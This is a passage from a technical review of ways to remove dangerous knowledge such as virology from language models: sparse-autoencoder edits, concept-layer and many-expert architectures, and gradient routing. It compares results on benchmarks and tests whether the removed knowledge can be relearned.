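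- the activation of the chosen features on forget data
- the change in the model's hidden states on retain data
- the change in its final hidden states on a few harmless sentences about the same subject, which helps it keep writing fluently

CRISP suppresses only the chosen features, whereas RMU moves the whole hidden state. CRISP's fine-tuning trains small matrices that a developer can merge into the model's weights, so that an attacker has no separate part to leave out.

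Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings for each method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, where lower is better, and on related but harmless questions, where higher is better.

| Model and subject | WMDP, original | WMDP, RMU | WMDP, CRISP | Related, original | Related, RMU | Related, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 68.3 | 34.5 | 30.9 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
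| Gemma 2 2B, biology | 55.3 | 27.8 | 29.7 | 55.3 | 48.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cybersecurity | 41.0 | 33.7 | 29.4 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, cybersecurity | 33.9 | 28.7 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

CRISP's main advantage is in biology, where it preserved more of the neighbouring knowledge. It also left the models more fluent. When asked to continue a sentence about viral replication, the RMU version of Llama produced a string of disconnected words, while the CRISP version gave a sensible account of viral proteins.

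Low scores alone cannot rule out suppression, partly because the training objective rewards low feature activations. The model could lower the loss by moving the same information into a direction that the SAE doesn't measure, or by blocking it just before the layers that researchers measure. Ashuach and colleagues say that residual information may persist and that resistance to extraction remains an open question. Deeb and Roger's relearning test could show whether something like this had happened.

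### Editing the weights directly

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, used an SAE to edit stored weights without any fine-tuning. Their method, PISCES, relies on a property of the MLP layer, whose output is a weighted sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is a fixed list of weights that the neuron writes to the residual stream. Because the output is a sum of these vectors, an SAE trained on MLP outputs can also break down each vector into features. PISCES then works as follows:

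1. Vocabulary projection finds features that promote or suppress tokens related to the concept, and a person checks the list.
2. The SAE measures how strongly each neuron's vector contains those features.
3. In the vectors that contain them strongly, PISCES sets the features to negative values.
4. The decoder rebuilds the vectors, and the new versions replace the old ones in the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, baseball and uranium, using open-ended questions, which are hard to answer by guessing. The edits lowered accuracy on these concepts to 14.3% of its original level in Gemma 2 2B and 7.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on similar subjects stayed at 84% and 88%, and on general questions at 97% and 99%.

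They then fine-tuned the edited models on text about each concept, after filtering out passages that contained answers to the test questions. With PISCES, accuracy rose to 51.5% of its original level in Gemma and 65.4% in Llama, so retraining restored about 43% and 63% of the accuracy the edits had removed. RMU was less resistant to retraining, with accuracy returning to 79.4% and 93.2%. On Gemma, MEMIT, a method for editing many facts at once, was about as resistant as PISCES, at 52.1%, but it had reduced accuracy on general questions to 57% of its original level.

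The test may overstate how much knowledge survived. Text about Harry Potter can help a model work out answers that the text does not state, so the facts are not independent in the way Deeb and Roger require. One rival method ended at 103% of the original accuracy, which suggests the fine-tuning also taught the models something. Retraining the original models on the same text would have controlled for this. PISCES still resisted relearning better than RMU, but these figures are far from those expected of a model that had lost the knowledge.

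Two limitations of the method may partly explain the recovery. Gur-Arieh and colleagues edit only the MLP layers, but note that attention heads may also store knowledge. They also say vocabulary projection is less reliable in early layers, where the edits by Guo and colleagues resisted relearning best.

Readable edits are not necessarily more durable. Xiao and colleagues got the strongest relearning results on WMDP described earlier with a method that doesn't use labelled features. Their experiments differ too much from those on PISCES to rank the two methods, but readable edits have not yet shown a clear advantage in removing knowledge.

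### Knowledge in the reconstruction error

An SAE can only help locate knowledge that its features represent. The rest of the activation is in the error ε, which has no labels. The usual clamp adds a correction to the original activation h, so everything in ε passes through to the later layers.

A developer could discard the error by passing on only the reconstruction ĥ. In *LLM Neurosurgeon*, Zhou, Patil and colleagues tried to remove topics from Gemma 2 9B with a method that does this, according to *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026). When Zehavi and colleagues made the same substitution in smaller models, performance on retain data and Wikipedia text fell before they had removed any features, so the error contains information that the model uses. PISCES has a similar problem because each vector it rebuilds loses its error. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit how many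 vectors they edit for this reason, and they found that accuracy on general questions tended to be lower for concepts with more selected features.

Narrow subjects are especially likely to end up in the error. In a simplified account by Zehavi and colleagues, an activation is a sum of unrelated concepts, and the reconstruction loss is

E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …,

where Eⱼ is the average squared size of concept j's contribution and Cⱼ is the share of it that the SAE captures. They estimated these sizes in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned the TOFU facts. The three main directions of the background were about 329 times as large as the three main directions that remained in the forget data after removing that background. At this ratio, capturing another 1% of the background lowers the loss more than three times as much as capturing the whole target. The estimate is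 rough, because what remains after subtracting the background isn't purely about the forgotten authors.

The size of a contribution to a model's activations is a poor guide to its importance to a developer. A few details of a laboratory method could matter a great deal for safety but account for very little of the variation in those activations.

Zehavi and colleagues changed the SAE's training to correct for this. Their method, SCALPEL, generates many paraphrases and translations of the facts about one author. It adds a contrastive loss that trains the SAE to represent these versions with similar features and retain text with different ones. The five most selective features for an author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author as on the background with an ordinary SAE, and 24.5 times as active with SCALPEL.

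On TOFU, SCALPEL removed knowledge of the chosen authors with much less damage than an ordinary SAE and was competitive with RMU. The experiments used three models of one to two billion parameters. SCALPEL needs a list of the facts to be forgotten, so it can't reveal knowledge that nobody has thought to look for. It subtracts the chosen features while the model runs, and Zehavi and colleagues say this does not erase the trace of the knowledge in the weights. An attacker who has the weights can run the model without the subtraction.

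### What a list of features can verify

A larger SAE can reduce the error, but it also divides concepts more finely, so a list of dangerous features depends on the SAE's size. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for viruses, active on 3% of the forget tokens. A larger SAE might split it into 30 narrower features, each active on a different 0.1% of the tokens. A method that removes the 20 most active features would then cover only two-thirds of the tokens that the single feature covered.

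Unrelated concepts can also share a feature. Two of the features CRISP selected in Gemma had labels about flowers and financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues checked the underlying text and found that the flower feature was also active on viral replication, and the financial one on poisoning and terrorism. An inspector who read only the labels would have missed both. PISCES worked best on concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and less well on uranium, for which the SAE had no such features.

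Labels can still be useful. Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features from their Neuronpedia descriptions alone, without any forget data, and after trying a range of thresholds they lowered WMDP scores further than RMU did. Li and colleagues used their detector's features to find out why it sometimes blocked harmless answers. One responsible feature was active on phrases such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget data. The detector had partly learned a style of writing, a mistake that would be hard to find in an ordinary classifier.

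An inspector can therefore use a feature list to check what a developer targeted and to spot some errors. To show that nothing else in the model holds the knowledge, the inspector would need to account for the reconstruction error at every layer and would need a new SAE trained on the edited model. The old SAE describes how the model stored concepts before the edit, so its virology features could be inactive even if the model still stored the same facts in a direction the SAE never learned.

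## Can a model be built from parts that each stand for a concept?

Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to a model that has already been trained, and nothing in that training pushed the model to store its knowledge in the features the autoencoder finds. Developers could instead build interpretable parts into the model before training, so that it learns through them. Two designs take this approach in models with billions of parameters. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, passes its last hidden state through a layer of named concepts just before the output. Monet, from researchers in South Korea, divides each MLP layer into 262,144 small experts, each intended to handle a single concept.

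### A layer of named concepts

The weights of Steerling came out in February with a short post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), and the full method followed in June in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Most of the model is a fairly ordinary transformer, although it fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. The unusual part comes at the end. Where another model would turn its final hidden state h directly into scores for each possible token, Steerling first splits it into three parts:

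h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a sum over about 33,000 known concepts, each with a name, a direction and an activation between 0 and 1. The second, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 discovered concepts, which are unnamed and which the model learns on its own. The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts don't capture. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any one token.

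The last step of the model is linear, so the score of a token y, whose output weights are w, also splits exactly into three:

score(y) = k·w + u·w + ε·w.

The first two terms split further into one number per concept. For example, when a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, the model's answer draws on concepts such as "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", and anyone can see from these numbers how much each concept contributed.

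This arithmetic doesn't ensure that a concept matches its name, so Guide Labs needed labelled text. It had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags into a library of concepts, and trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages. The labels are of mixed quality. Human annotators reviewed the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, and judged them to be a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and incoherent in 17%.

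A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, without saying where. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept is present in at least one token,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are its activations on the n tokens. With three tokens at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this comes to 0.93. The loss is low if the passage has the label and high if it doesn't.

Three more losses act alongside it. The usual prediction loss trains the model to fill in the right tokens. A reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match what is left of h after the correctly labelled concepts are subtracted. An independence loss penalises correlation between k and u, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the labelled ones. Guide Labs also randomly switched off some of the remainder during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, to reduce the model's reliance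 on it. For much of the run, it fed in the correct labels in place of the model's own concept activations, because those activations can otherwise come to carry extra information. The activation for "sports", for example, might also encode gender.

### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens, and the main phase ran on 320 A100 chips for about 21 days. All the results that follow are the company's own.

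Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 49.3% for DeepSeek 7B, each of which used about twice as much training compute as Steerling. Its lead comes entirely from mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Steerling scores 44.4% and the other two score 13.1% and 17.4%. On the five benchmarks that don't test maths, it trails both by two to three points. LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked tokens as Steerling does and also used about twice the compute, averages ten points higher than Steerling across the seven benchmarks.

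A better way to isolate how much the concept layer harms performance is to train the same model with and without it. Guide Labs did this for small models of two types and found a small gap in prediction loss that did not widen with scale. The largest of these runs used about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and training Steerling took about 250 times as many, so the claim that the gap stays constant at Steerling's size is an extrapolation. It has some support, since a curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling and its actual loss was 2.72.

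The company also claims that interpretability improves with scale. It tracked four measures: how well the model detects its labelled concepts, how independent k and u are, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the words a concept promotes match its name. All four improved with compute across the small models, though with a lot of scatter. Steerling came close to the predicted values on three and did better than predicted on independence. But in the last third of the main training run, the two kinds of concept became much more entangled, and a shorter second phase of training only partly undid this.

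The third measure matters most for removal, but Steerling's value of 87.6% is less impressive than it sounds because it counts known and discovered concepts together. For example, if known concepts add 3 to a token's score, discovered ones add 4 and the remainder adds 1, concepts account for seven-eighths of the prediction, or 87.5%. But the known concepts, which are the ones with names, account for only three-eighths, so an inspector reading the names would miss most of what produced the token.

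The discovered concepts also overlap. To save memory, Guide Labs built the directions for all 100,000 of them from just 256 underlying directions, so the concept layer has the same problem that virology, baking and chess had when they shared two neurons.

### Suppressing a concept

Guide Labs suppresses a concept in two ways at once while the model runs. It pushes the hidden states in the later layers away from the concept's direction, and it lowers the final scores of the words the concept favours. Subtracting all of the concept's effects on the scores would also raise the words it disfavours. For example, if a concept about publishing adds 2 to the score of "Penguin" and takes 1 from the score of "problem", subtracting three times its effect lowers "Penguin" by 6 but raises "problem" by 3. When Guide Labs suppressed a real publishing concept this way, the scores of unrelated words such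 as "breakpoint" rose. It now subtracts only the positive effects, so the other words' scores are not changed by this step.

This example shows that the method lowers the scores of a subject's characteristic words, but not that the model can no longer use what it knows about the subject. The right answer to a WMDP question is a single letter, and the key detail in a laboratory method might be a temperature or a number of hours. A virology concept wouldn't particularly raise the score of any of these. The company's steering scores measure only amplification, where the aim is to make the model write about a concept. Its steering tests and benchmark results include no attempt to restore a suppressed subject by fine-tuning or to find it in the remainder.

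Like the clamps on sparse autoencoder features, this is suppression, because the weights don't change.

A developer could not make the change permanent just by deleting a concept from the layer, because Steerling calculates the remainder as whatever is left of h after subtracting the concepts. Suppose h has a value of 10 in some direction, with 6 from a virology concept, 3 from discovered concepts and 1 from the remainder. Without the virology concept, the remainder becomes 10 − 3 = 7. The sum is still 10, so the model gives the same answer as before.

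The developer would have to cut off the remainder as well. Guide Labs reports that doing so has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in smaller models, training without a remainder reduced capability enough that Guide Labs kept it in Steerling. Even without the remainder, the discovered concepts could encode some of the virology, and fine-tuning could make them encode more.

### Readable labels and causal force

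A more serious objection is that the concept layer sits above the computation it is supposed to explain. The layers below it can store virology in any form, however tangled, combine it with other facts and reach an answer before any concept appears. If asked how many days an infection takes to show symptoms, the model might recall the virus in its middle layers and pass only a number to the concept layer. The concept layer could then correctly attribute the answer to "Small Number Representations", a real entry in Steerling's library. Guide Labs says its guarantee covers particular questions about the output and does not extend to every neuron or attention head.

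Training for readability can also produce labels that don't affect the model's predictions. The concept loss rewards Steerling for activating "virology" on passages about virology, whether or not it uses that activation to predict anything. Guide Labs makes the same criticism of probes, which can find information that a model never uses. The criticism also applies to Guide Labs' own figure for how well Steerling detects known concepts, an AUC of 96.2% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect).

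The company has two replies. The first is that the concepts lie on the path to the output, so changing a concept's activation while holding the remainder fixed moves the scores by exactly the predicted amount. This is true, and it is a stronger guarantee than a probe or an ordinary sparse autoencoder provides, but it covers only the last step of the computation.

The second reply is that steering works. In a first test, Guide Labs injected the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model rate, from 0 to 2, how strongly each concept came through in the resulting text. The average was 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt described the concept, and 1.07 with injection. As critics would expect, though, roughly a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the team injected them, and the text became less fluent.

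Guide Labs attributed this to the absence of injected concepts in training. It added four short training phases that rewarded Steerling for activating the injected concept and for using words typical of it, and the score rose to 1.25. This fixed the steering problem, but it made the result weaker evidence against the objection, because the model had now been trained to respond to injected concepts. The result also shows only that a concept's direction is sufficient to bring up a subject. Removal requires the direction to be necessary, which amplification cannot test.

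### A quarter of a million experts

*MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) puts the readable parts lower in the model, in place of the MLP layers. It builds on the idea behind sparse autoencoders, that a model needs far more units than usual for each to hold one concept. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models have too few experts for this, so each expert covers many unrelated subjects.

The obstacle is memory. Monet gets around it by assembling each expert from two halves. Every layer has 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can join any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. For an input x, the expert made from first half i and second half j computes

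E(x) = Vⱼ · σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ,

where Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the first half, Vⱼ and cⱼ to the second, and σ is a simple function that sets negative values to zero. Doubling the number of halves quadruples the number of experts, so the parameters grow only with the square root of the expert count. In the version with 1.4 billion parameters, each half has about 33,000 weights, so the 1,024 halves in a layer need about 34 million. The same number of separate experts would need about 17 billion per layer.

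A router scores the first halves and second halves separately, keeps the highest-scoring few of each, and weights each expert formed by pairing them by the product of its two scores. Two extra losses encourage the router to use all the halves about equally over many tokens, but to concentrate its scores on a few for any one token. No loss specifies which concept an expert should represent.

Monet performs only slightly worse than a standard model of similar size. Park and colleagues trained Monet and a standard Llama design on the same 100 billion tokens. At 1.4 billion parameters, the better of Monet's two versions, which differ slightly in how they split the experts, averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for a Llama of similar size. At about four billion parameters, Monet scored 51.1% and Llama 52.0%.

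Some of the experts seem very specific. One responds to chemical formulas and another to the names of US states. One responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area", while a different one responds to the same letters in "Bayesian". But the "Bay Area" expert also responds to "Water" in the names of water authorities, so that label doesn't fully describe it. Park and colleagues present these as examples and say they have not measured how accurate descriptions of the experts are in general.

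### Switching off a subject

To remove a subject, Park and colleagues switched off the experts that the router chose at least twice as often for that subject as for any other. Across 14 MMLU subjects, this disabled an average of about 2% of the experts per subject.

Accuracy on the chosen subject fell by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points. Chemistry lost the most, biology lost 4.7 points, and law and the catch-all category "other" lost less than one. Most other subjects changed by about a point or less, although biology and health affected each other by up to 1.9 points. By comparison, switching off sparse autoencoder features in a Gemma model lowered nearly all scores, because the autoencoder's reconstruction error also reduced accuracy.

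The edits were precise, but the model had little knowledge to remove. It scored about 35% on MMLU overall, 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing. An average fall of 2.7 points is roughly a quarter of that margin, so most of what the model knew about a typical subject seems to have survived.

The result was clearer for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained a second model on code and switched off the experts for one language at a time. They measured the share of problems the model solved in at least one of 100 attempts. The table shows the changes in this share in percentage points.

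| Language switched off | Share of experts | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | 3.4% | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | 5.2% | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | 3.1% | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | 4.1% | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | −9.1 | −1.4 |

This is good evidence that the experts specialise, but weaker evidence that the model lost an ability. JavaScript had by far the most experts and suffered the smallest drop, so the number of experts is a poor guide to how much the model depends on them. When Park and colleagues switched off the Python experts and asked for a Python function that returns the length of a string, the model began writing a C-style program. On another problem it produced a shell script. The model may have forgotten Python, or it may only have lost the signal to write in Python. A relearning test might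 help distinguish these possibilities, but their evaluation measures performance only with the experts switched off.

The method also reduced offensive text. Switching off the 4% of experts most associated with toxicity lowered the chance of a toxic reply to provocative prompts from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Switching off 14% lowered it to 56% but slightly reduced benchmark scores.

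### What the deletion leaves behind

Monet builds its experts from shared halves, which makes the model practical but also makes it hard to delete anything from it. Each half is shared by 512 experts, so no expert has weights of its own. Switching off one expert blocks one pairing of halves but leaves the weights unchanged, because other experts still use both halves. Someone who has the weights can therefore remove the block.

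A developer could permanently delete a half if all 512 experts that use it dealt with the unwanted subject. Monet's router makes one set of choices for every four layers, and each set includes about 6,600 biology experts. If these filled whole rows of the 512 × 512 grid, the developer could delete about 13 first halves and lose nothing else. If they were scattered at random, every first half would have about 13 biology experts and 499 others. Nothing in the training groups a subject's experts into rows, and Park and colleagues report only the totals, so it isn't clear which arrangement is closer to the real one.

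Monet still comes closer to removal than Steerling does. Monet's experts make up its MLP layers, so switching them off changes the computation as it happens, whereas Steerling's concepts describe the result after the layers below have finished. Steerling's advantage is that a person chose and named the concepts to look for, while a developer has to observe Monet's experts to find out what they do. Like PISCES, Monet leaves attention unchanged.

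Follow-up work on Monet is modest so far. A LessWrong explainer, also titled *Monet* and written by someone not involved in the research, suggests letting each router pick just one expert, which would make it simpler to swap one concept for another. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures* describes an attempt to develop the design further and asks for collaborators. Such extreme numbers of experts may not be needed for readability, since *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons inside ordinary mixture-of-experts models are often devoted to a single concept. But readability alone doesn't allow a clean deletion, and neither Steerling nor Monet was trained to reserve any weights for one subject.

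## Can training confine knowledge to parameters that are later deleted?

A developer who uses Monet or a sparse autoencoder has to find out after training which parts of the model deal with virology. The developer could instead reserve some parameters for virology before training, arrange the training so that virology text mainly changes those parameters, and delete them at the end. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, argue that researchers don't need to understand a whole network to make strong claims about its safety, and that controlling where it keeps a few dangerous capabilities might be enough.

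### Masking the gradient

In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error. For every weight, it calculates a gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. The optimiser then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so any text can change any weight. Gradient routing interferes with the backward step:

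1. The developer labels the tokens or documents that carry the unwanted knowledge.
2. On labelled text, a mask multiplies the gradients by 1 in the reserved parts of the network and by 0 elsewhere.
3. The model trains from scratch on all the text, with these masks in place.
4. The developer ablates the reserved parts.

In code, the mask takes one line. If a layer computes activations a, gradient routing replaces them with

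m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where m is the mask and stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the model's predictions stay the same and only its learning changes. Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations 2, 5 and 1, and the third is reserved for virology. On a virology token the mask is (0, 0, 1). The layer still outputs (2, 5, 1), but the error can only travel back through the third neuron, so the weights that feed the other two stay as they were. On a text about baking the mask is (1, 1, 1), and training proceeds normally.

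### Stories about forests

Cloud and colleagues first tried this for unlearning on a transformer with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The forget data was the 20% or so of stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They added neurons to some layers and routed chosen tokens in the forest stories to these new neurons. On those tokens, they slowed or reversed learning in the original neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

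They compared the gradient-routed model with a filtered model and with RMU, then retrained each on 64 forest stories. When they had labelled every forest story, the filtered model resisted retraining best. Retraining undid most of RMU's effect, and gradient routing did no better than RMU once they corrected for the general damage that routing had done to the model.

Gradient routing did much better when only some forest stories were labeled and the rest were treated as ordinary stories in training. It raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. It also raised the loss on the other stories, and this increase grew with the amount of text routed.

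Cloud and colleagues also tried a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens connected with virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons did a lot of general damage, raising the loss by 1.69 on the biology texts that accompany WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. A short round of training on web pages repaired most of this. They then retrained the model on two of the biology texts. At the best point in this retraining, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web pages. The probability the model typically assigned to the right next token was therefore 17% lower than originally on biology and 3% lower on web pages.

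The difference shows that the 80 neurons held something specific to biology. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the difference, so the model had lost more than the ability to write those words. But an attack with two texts is very weak, and a 17% drop in confidence leaves the model far from ignorant of virology.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues suggest that an effect they call absorption explains how the method can outperform filtering when labels are missing. Both approaches use the same labels and let the unlabelled forest stories train the whole model. In their account, the labelled text creates useful features in the reserved neurons. Those neurons are also active on similar unlabelled text, where they help the model predict the next token. Since the prediction is already good, the rest of the network has little left to learn.

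When the reserved neurons help predict an unlabelled virology text, the whole network learns less from it. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the reserved neurons have raised p from 10% to 90%, the gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the training signal to the whole network is a ninth as strong.

Two of their other results fit this account. In one, they routed only the word "California" to a single channel of the residual stream in a model with 303 million parameters. The channel also came to represent "Sacramento", "Los", "Oregon" and "Texas", which they had not routed. In the other, they tested DEMix, an earlier design that gives each kind of text its own MLP and runs only one at a time. The forest MLP was switched off for unlabelled forest stories, so the main MLP had to learn about forests from them.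 When any labels were missing, deleting the forest MLP failed to remove the knowledge.

Absorption can also capture related knowledge that the developer wants to keep. The "California" channel captured other states, and a virology module might similarly capture parts of medicine.

### Selective gradient masking

The original method also leaks information from the forget data into ordinary neurons. A neuron's incoming weights determine its activation, and its outgoing weights pass that activation on. During the backward step, the error reaches the outgoing weights before it reaches the mask at the activation, so the outgoing weights of ordinary neurons are still updated on the forget data. The mask also cuts off the error to earlier layers, which distorts the gradients there.

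*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) fixes both problems with a variant called selective gradient masking. The method reserves some MLP neurons and attention heads in every layer. On forget data, it calculates the full gradient correctly, then discards the part for the other weights. It also sorts the training text into three groups instead of two, so a classifier can leave doubtful cases unlabelled.

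| Text | Reserved weights while the model predicts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | On | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |
| Labelled as retain data | Off | All other weights |

The last row gives the model practice at working without the reserved weights, so that their deletion does less harm.

Shilov and colleagues first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In each layer of a 64-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. They then withheld the labels from a growing share of the Spanish stories. They adjusted each token's score before measuring the loss, so that they would not mistake a model that had merely stopped using Spanish words for one that had lost its knowledge of Spanish.

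At every level of missing labels, the new variant retained less Spanish and more English than the original gradient routing. Filtering retained more English than either, but it removed less Spanish than the new variant whenever any labels were missing, and its removal failed quickly once even a few Spanish stories remained in the training data. Gradients from unlabelled Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. As the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less knowledge from unlabelled stories leaked into the other weights.

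In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, using a real, imperfect classifier to identify the biology articles. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter dropped the articles classified as biology, and the strict one also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. When the models had equal loss on other subjects, the one trained with selective gradient masking was worse at biology than either filtered model. It needed about 6% more compute to learn the other subjects equally well.

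They then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had never lost the subject. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and the one trained with selective gradient masking 92 million each. Restoring biology after masking thus took as much text as teaching it to a model that had never seen the articles, as expected if the knowledge had been removed. None of the results on sparse features or concept layers includes such a direct comparison. However, this comparison used a very small model and measured how well it predicts biology text, which is not the same as whether it can answer hard biology questions.

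### One core and several modules

These methods produce one model with one subject missing. A company might want to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories, cybersecurity knowledge to vetted security firms, and neither to the public. With filtering, it would have to train a separate model for each group. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all of these models from one training run.

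In every layer, GRAM has a large core MLP and a much smaller MLP, called a module, for each sensitive domain. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever are switched on:

output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …,

where each m is 1 or 0. The core is always on. Unlike in a mixture-of-experts model, no router chooses the modules. During training the label of the text decides, and afterwards the developer does.

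Three settings govern the training:

- **Auxiliary spread** applies to text from a sensitive domain. The core and the matching module both run, and the module always learns. The rest of the network learns only with this probability. At 0.5, a hundred batches of virology text update the virology module a hundred times and the core about fifty times.
- **Core robustness** applies to ordinary text. The core always runs and learns. With this probability, a randomly chosen module runs and learns alongside it.
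- **The auxiliary factor** sets how often text from a domain comes up. At 3, virology batches appear three times as often as they otherwise would, and ordinary batches appear less often to keep the total compute the same.

Raising the first setting improves quality but weakens isolation. In a small model trained on children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 improved performance on every kind of text, including the topics meant to be removed. The second setting caused problems at both extremes. At 0, the core worked well alone but got worse whenever a module was on, because it hadn't been trained on ordinary text with the modules on. At 1, the core came to depend on the modules and did badly without them. Roland and colleagues settled on values between 0.2 and 0.5.

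### The compute ratio

Differences in loss are hard to compare across subjects and model sizes. Roland and colleagues convert them into training time. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each domain as training goes on. The compute ratio of another model is

(training step at which the baseline had the same loss) ÷ (steps in the baseline's full training).

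Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology text reaches 2.50 at step 6,000. If a GRAM model without its virology module also has a loss of 2.50 on that text, it scores 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. A good score is therefore about 1 on everything the developer wants to keep and as low as possible on the rest.

Virology papers consist largely of ordinary English, so a model can predict much of their text without knowing any virology. Even a perfectly filtered model therefore scores well above 0, and its score is the target. This means that a score of 0.6 doesn't show that 60% of the virology is left. A low score can also reflect a small difference in loss. Roland and colleagues fit the baseline's progress with a power law, in which loss is inversely proportional to a small power of the number of steps. If that power were 0.1, a score of 0.6 would correspond to a loss only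 5% higher than the baseline's.

The next table gives the compute ratios for the children's stories, measured on models with 26 million parameters. Roland and colleagues treated four topics as sensitive, including alien encounters. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the data it should forget. FT-LoRA trains a core model on ordinary text alone, freezes it, and then trains a separate set of small add-on matrices on each sensitive topic.

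| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering almost exactly in every column, whereas retraining undid nearly everything that MaxEnt had achieved.

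### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens from each of four domains. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general papers went through the same processing as the specialist ones, so that a model could not improve on virology just by learning what a scientific paper looks like. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

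GRAM again nearly matched the filtered models on general text, on the domains it kept and on those it removed. To test whether the knowledge was only suppressed, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed domain, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models, but MaxEnt did not. GRAM needed one training run, while the filtered models needed five, one for each of the four domains and one with none of them.

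FT-LoRA did about as well as GRAM here, which matters because FT-LoRA is simpler, with a filtered model as its core. GRAM had two advantages over it, the first in combining domains. With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, while FT-LoRA got worse with several add-ons on. Four modules that combine freely give 16 different models from one training run.

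GRAM's second advantage appeared when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from the training data of models with 400 million parameters. GRAM activated and trained the core and every module on unlabelled text, while filtering and FT-LoRA had to treat that text as ordinary. With all four domains removed, GRAM scored 0.60 on them, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and FT-LoRA (lower is better). GRAM was slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. These scores were all measured before any retraining. To get this result, Roland and colleagues had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual size, so the method needs some tuning to handle poor labels.

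They think absorption is the likely reason, but say they do not yet know whether that explanation would hold up if tested directly. Evidence from several studies supports it, and the gradients that Shilov and colleagues measured come closest to showing it directly. Nobody has yet ruled out other explanations, so a developer who relies on absorption to catch mislabelled text has no rule for predicting how much it will catch.

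### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

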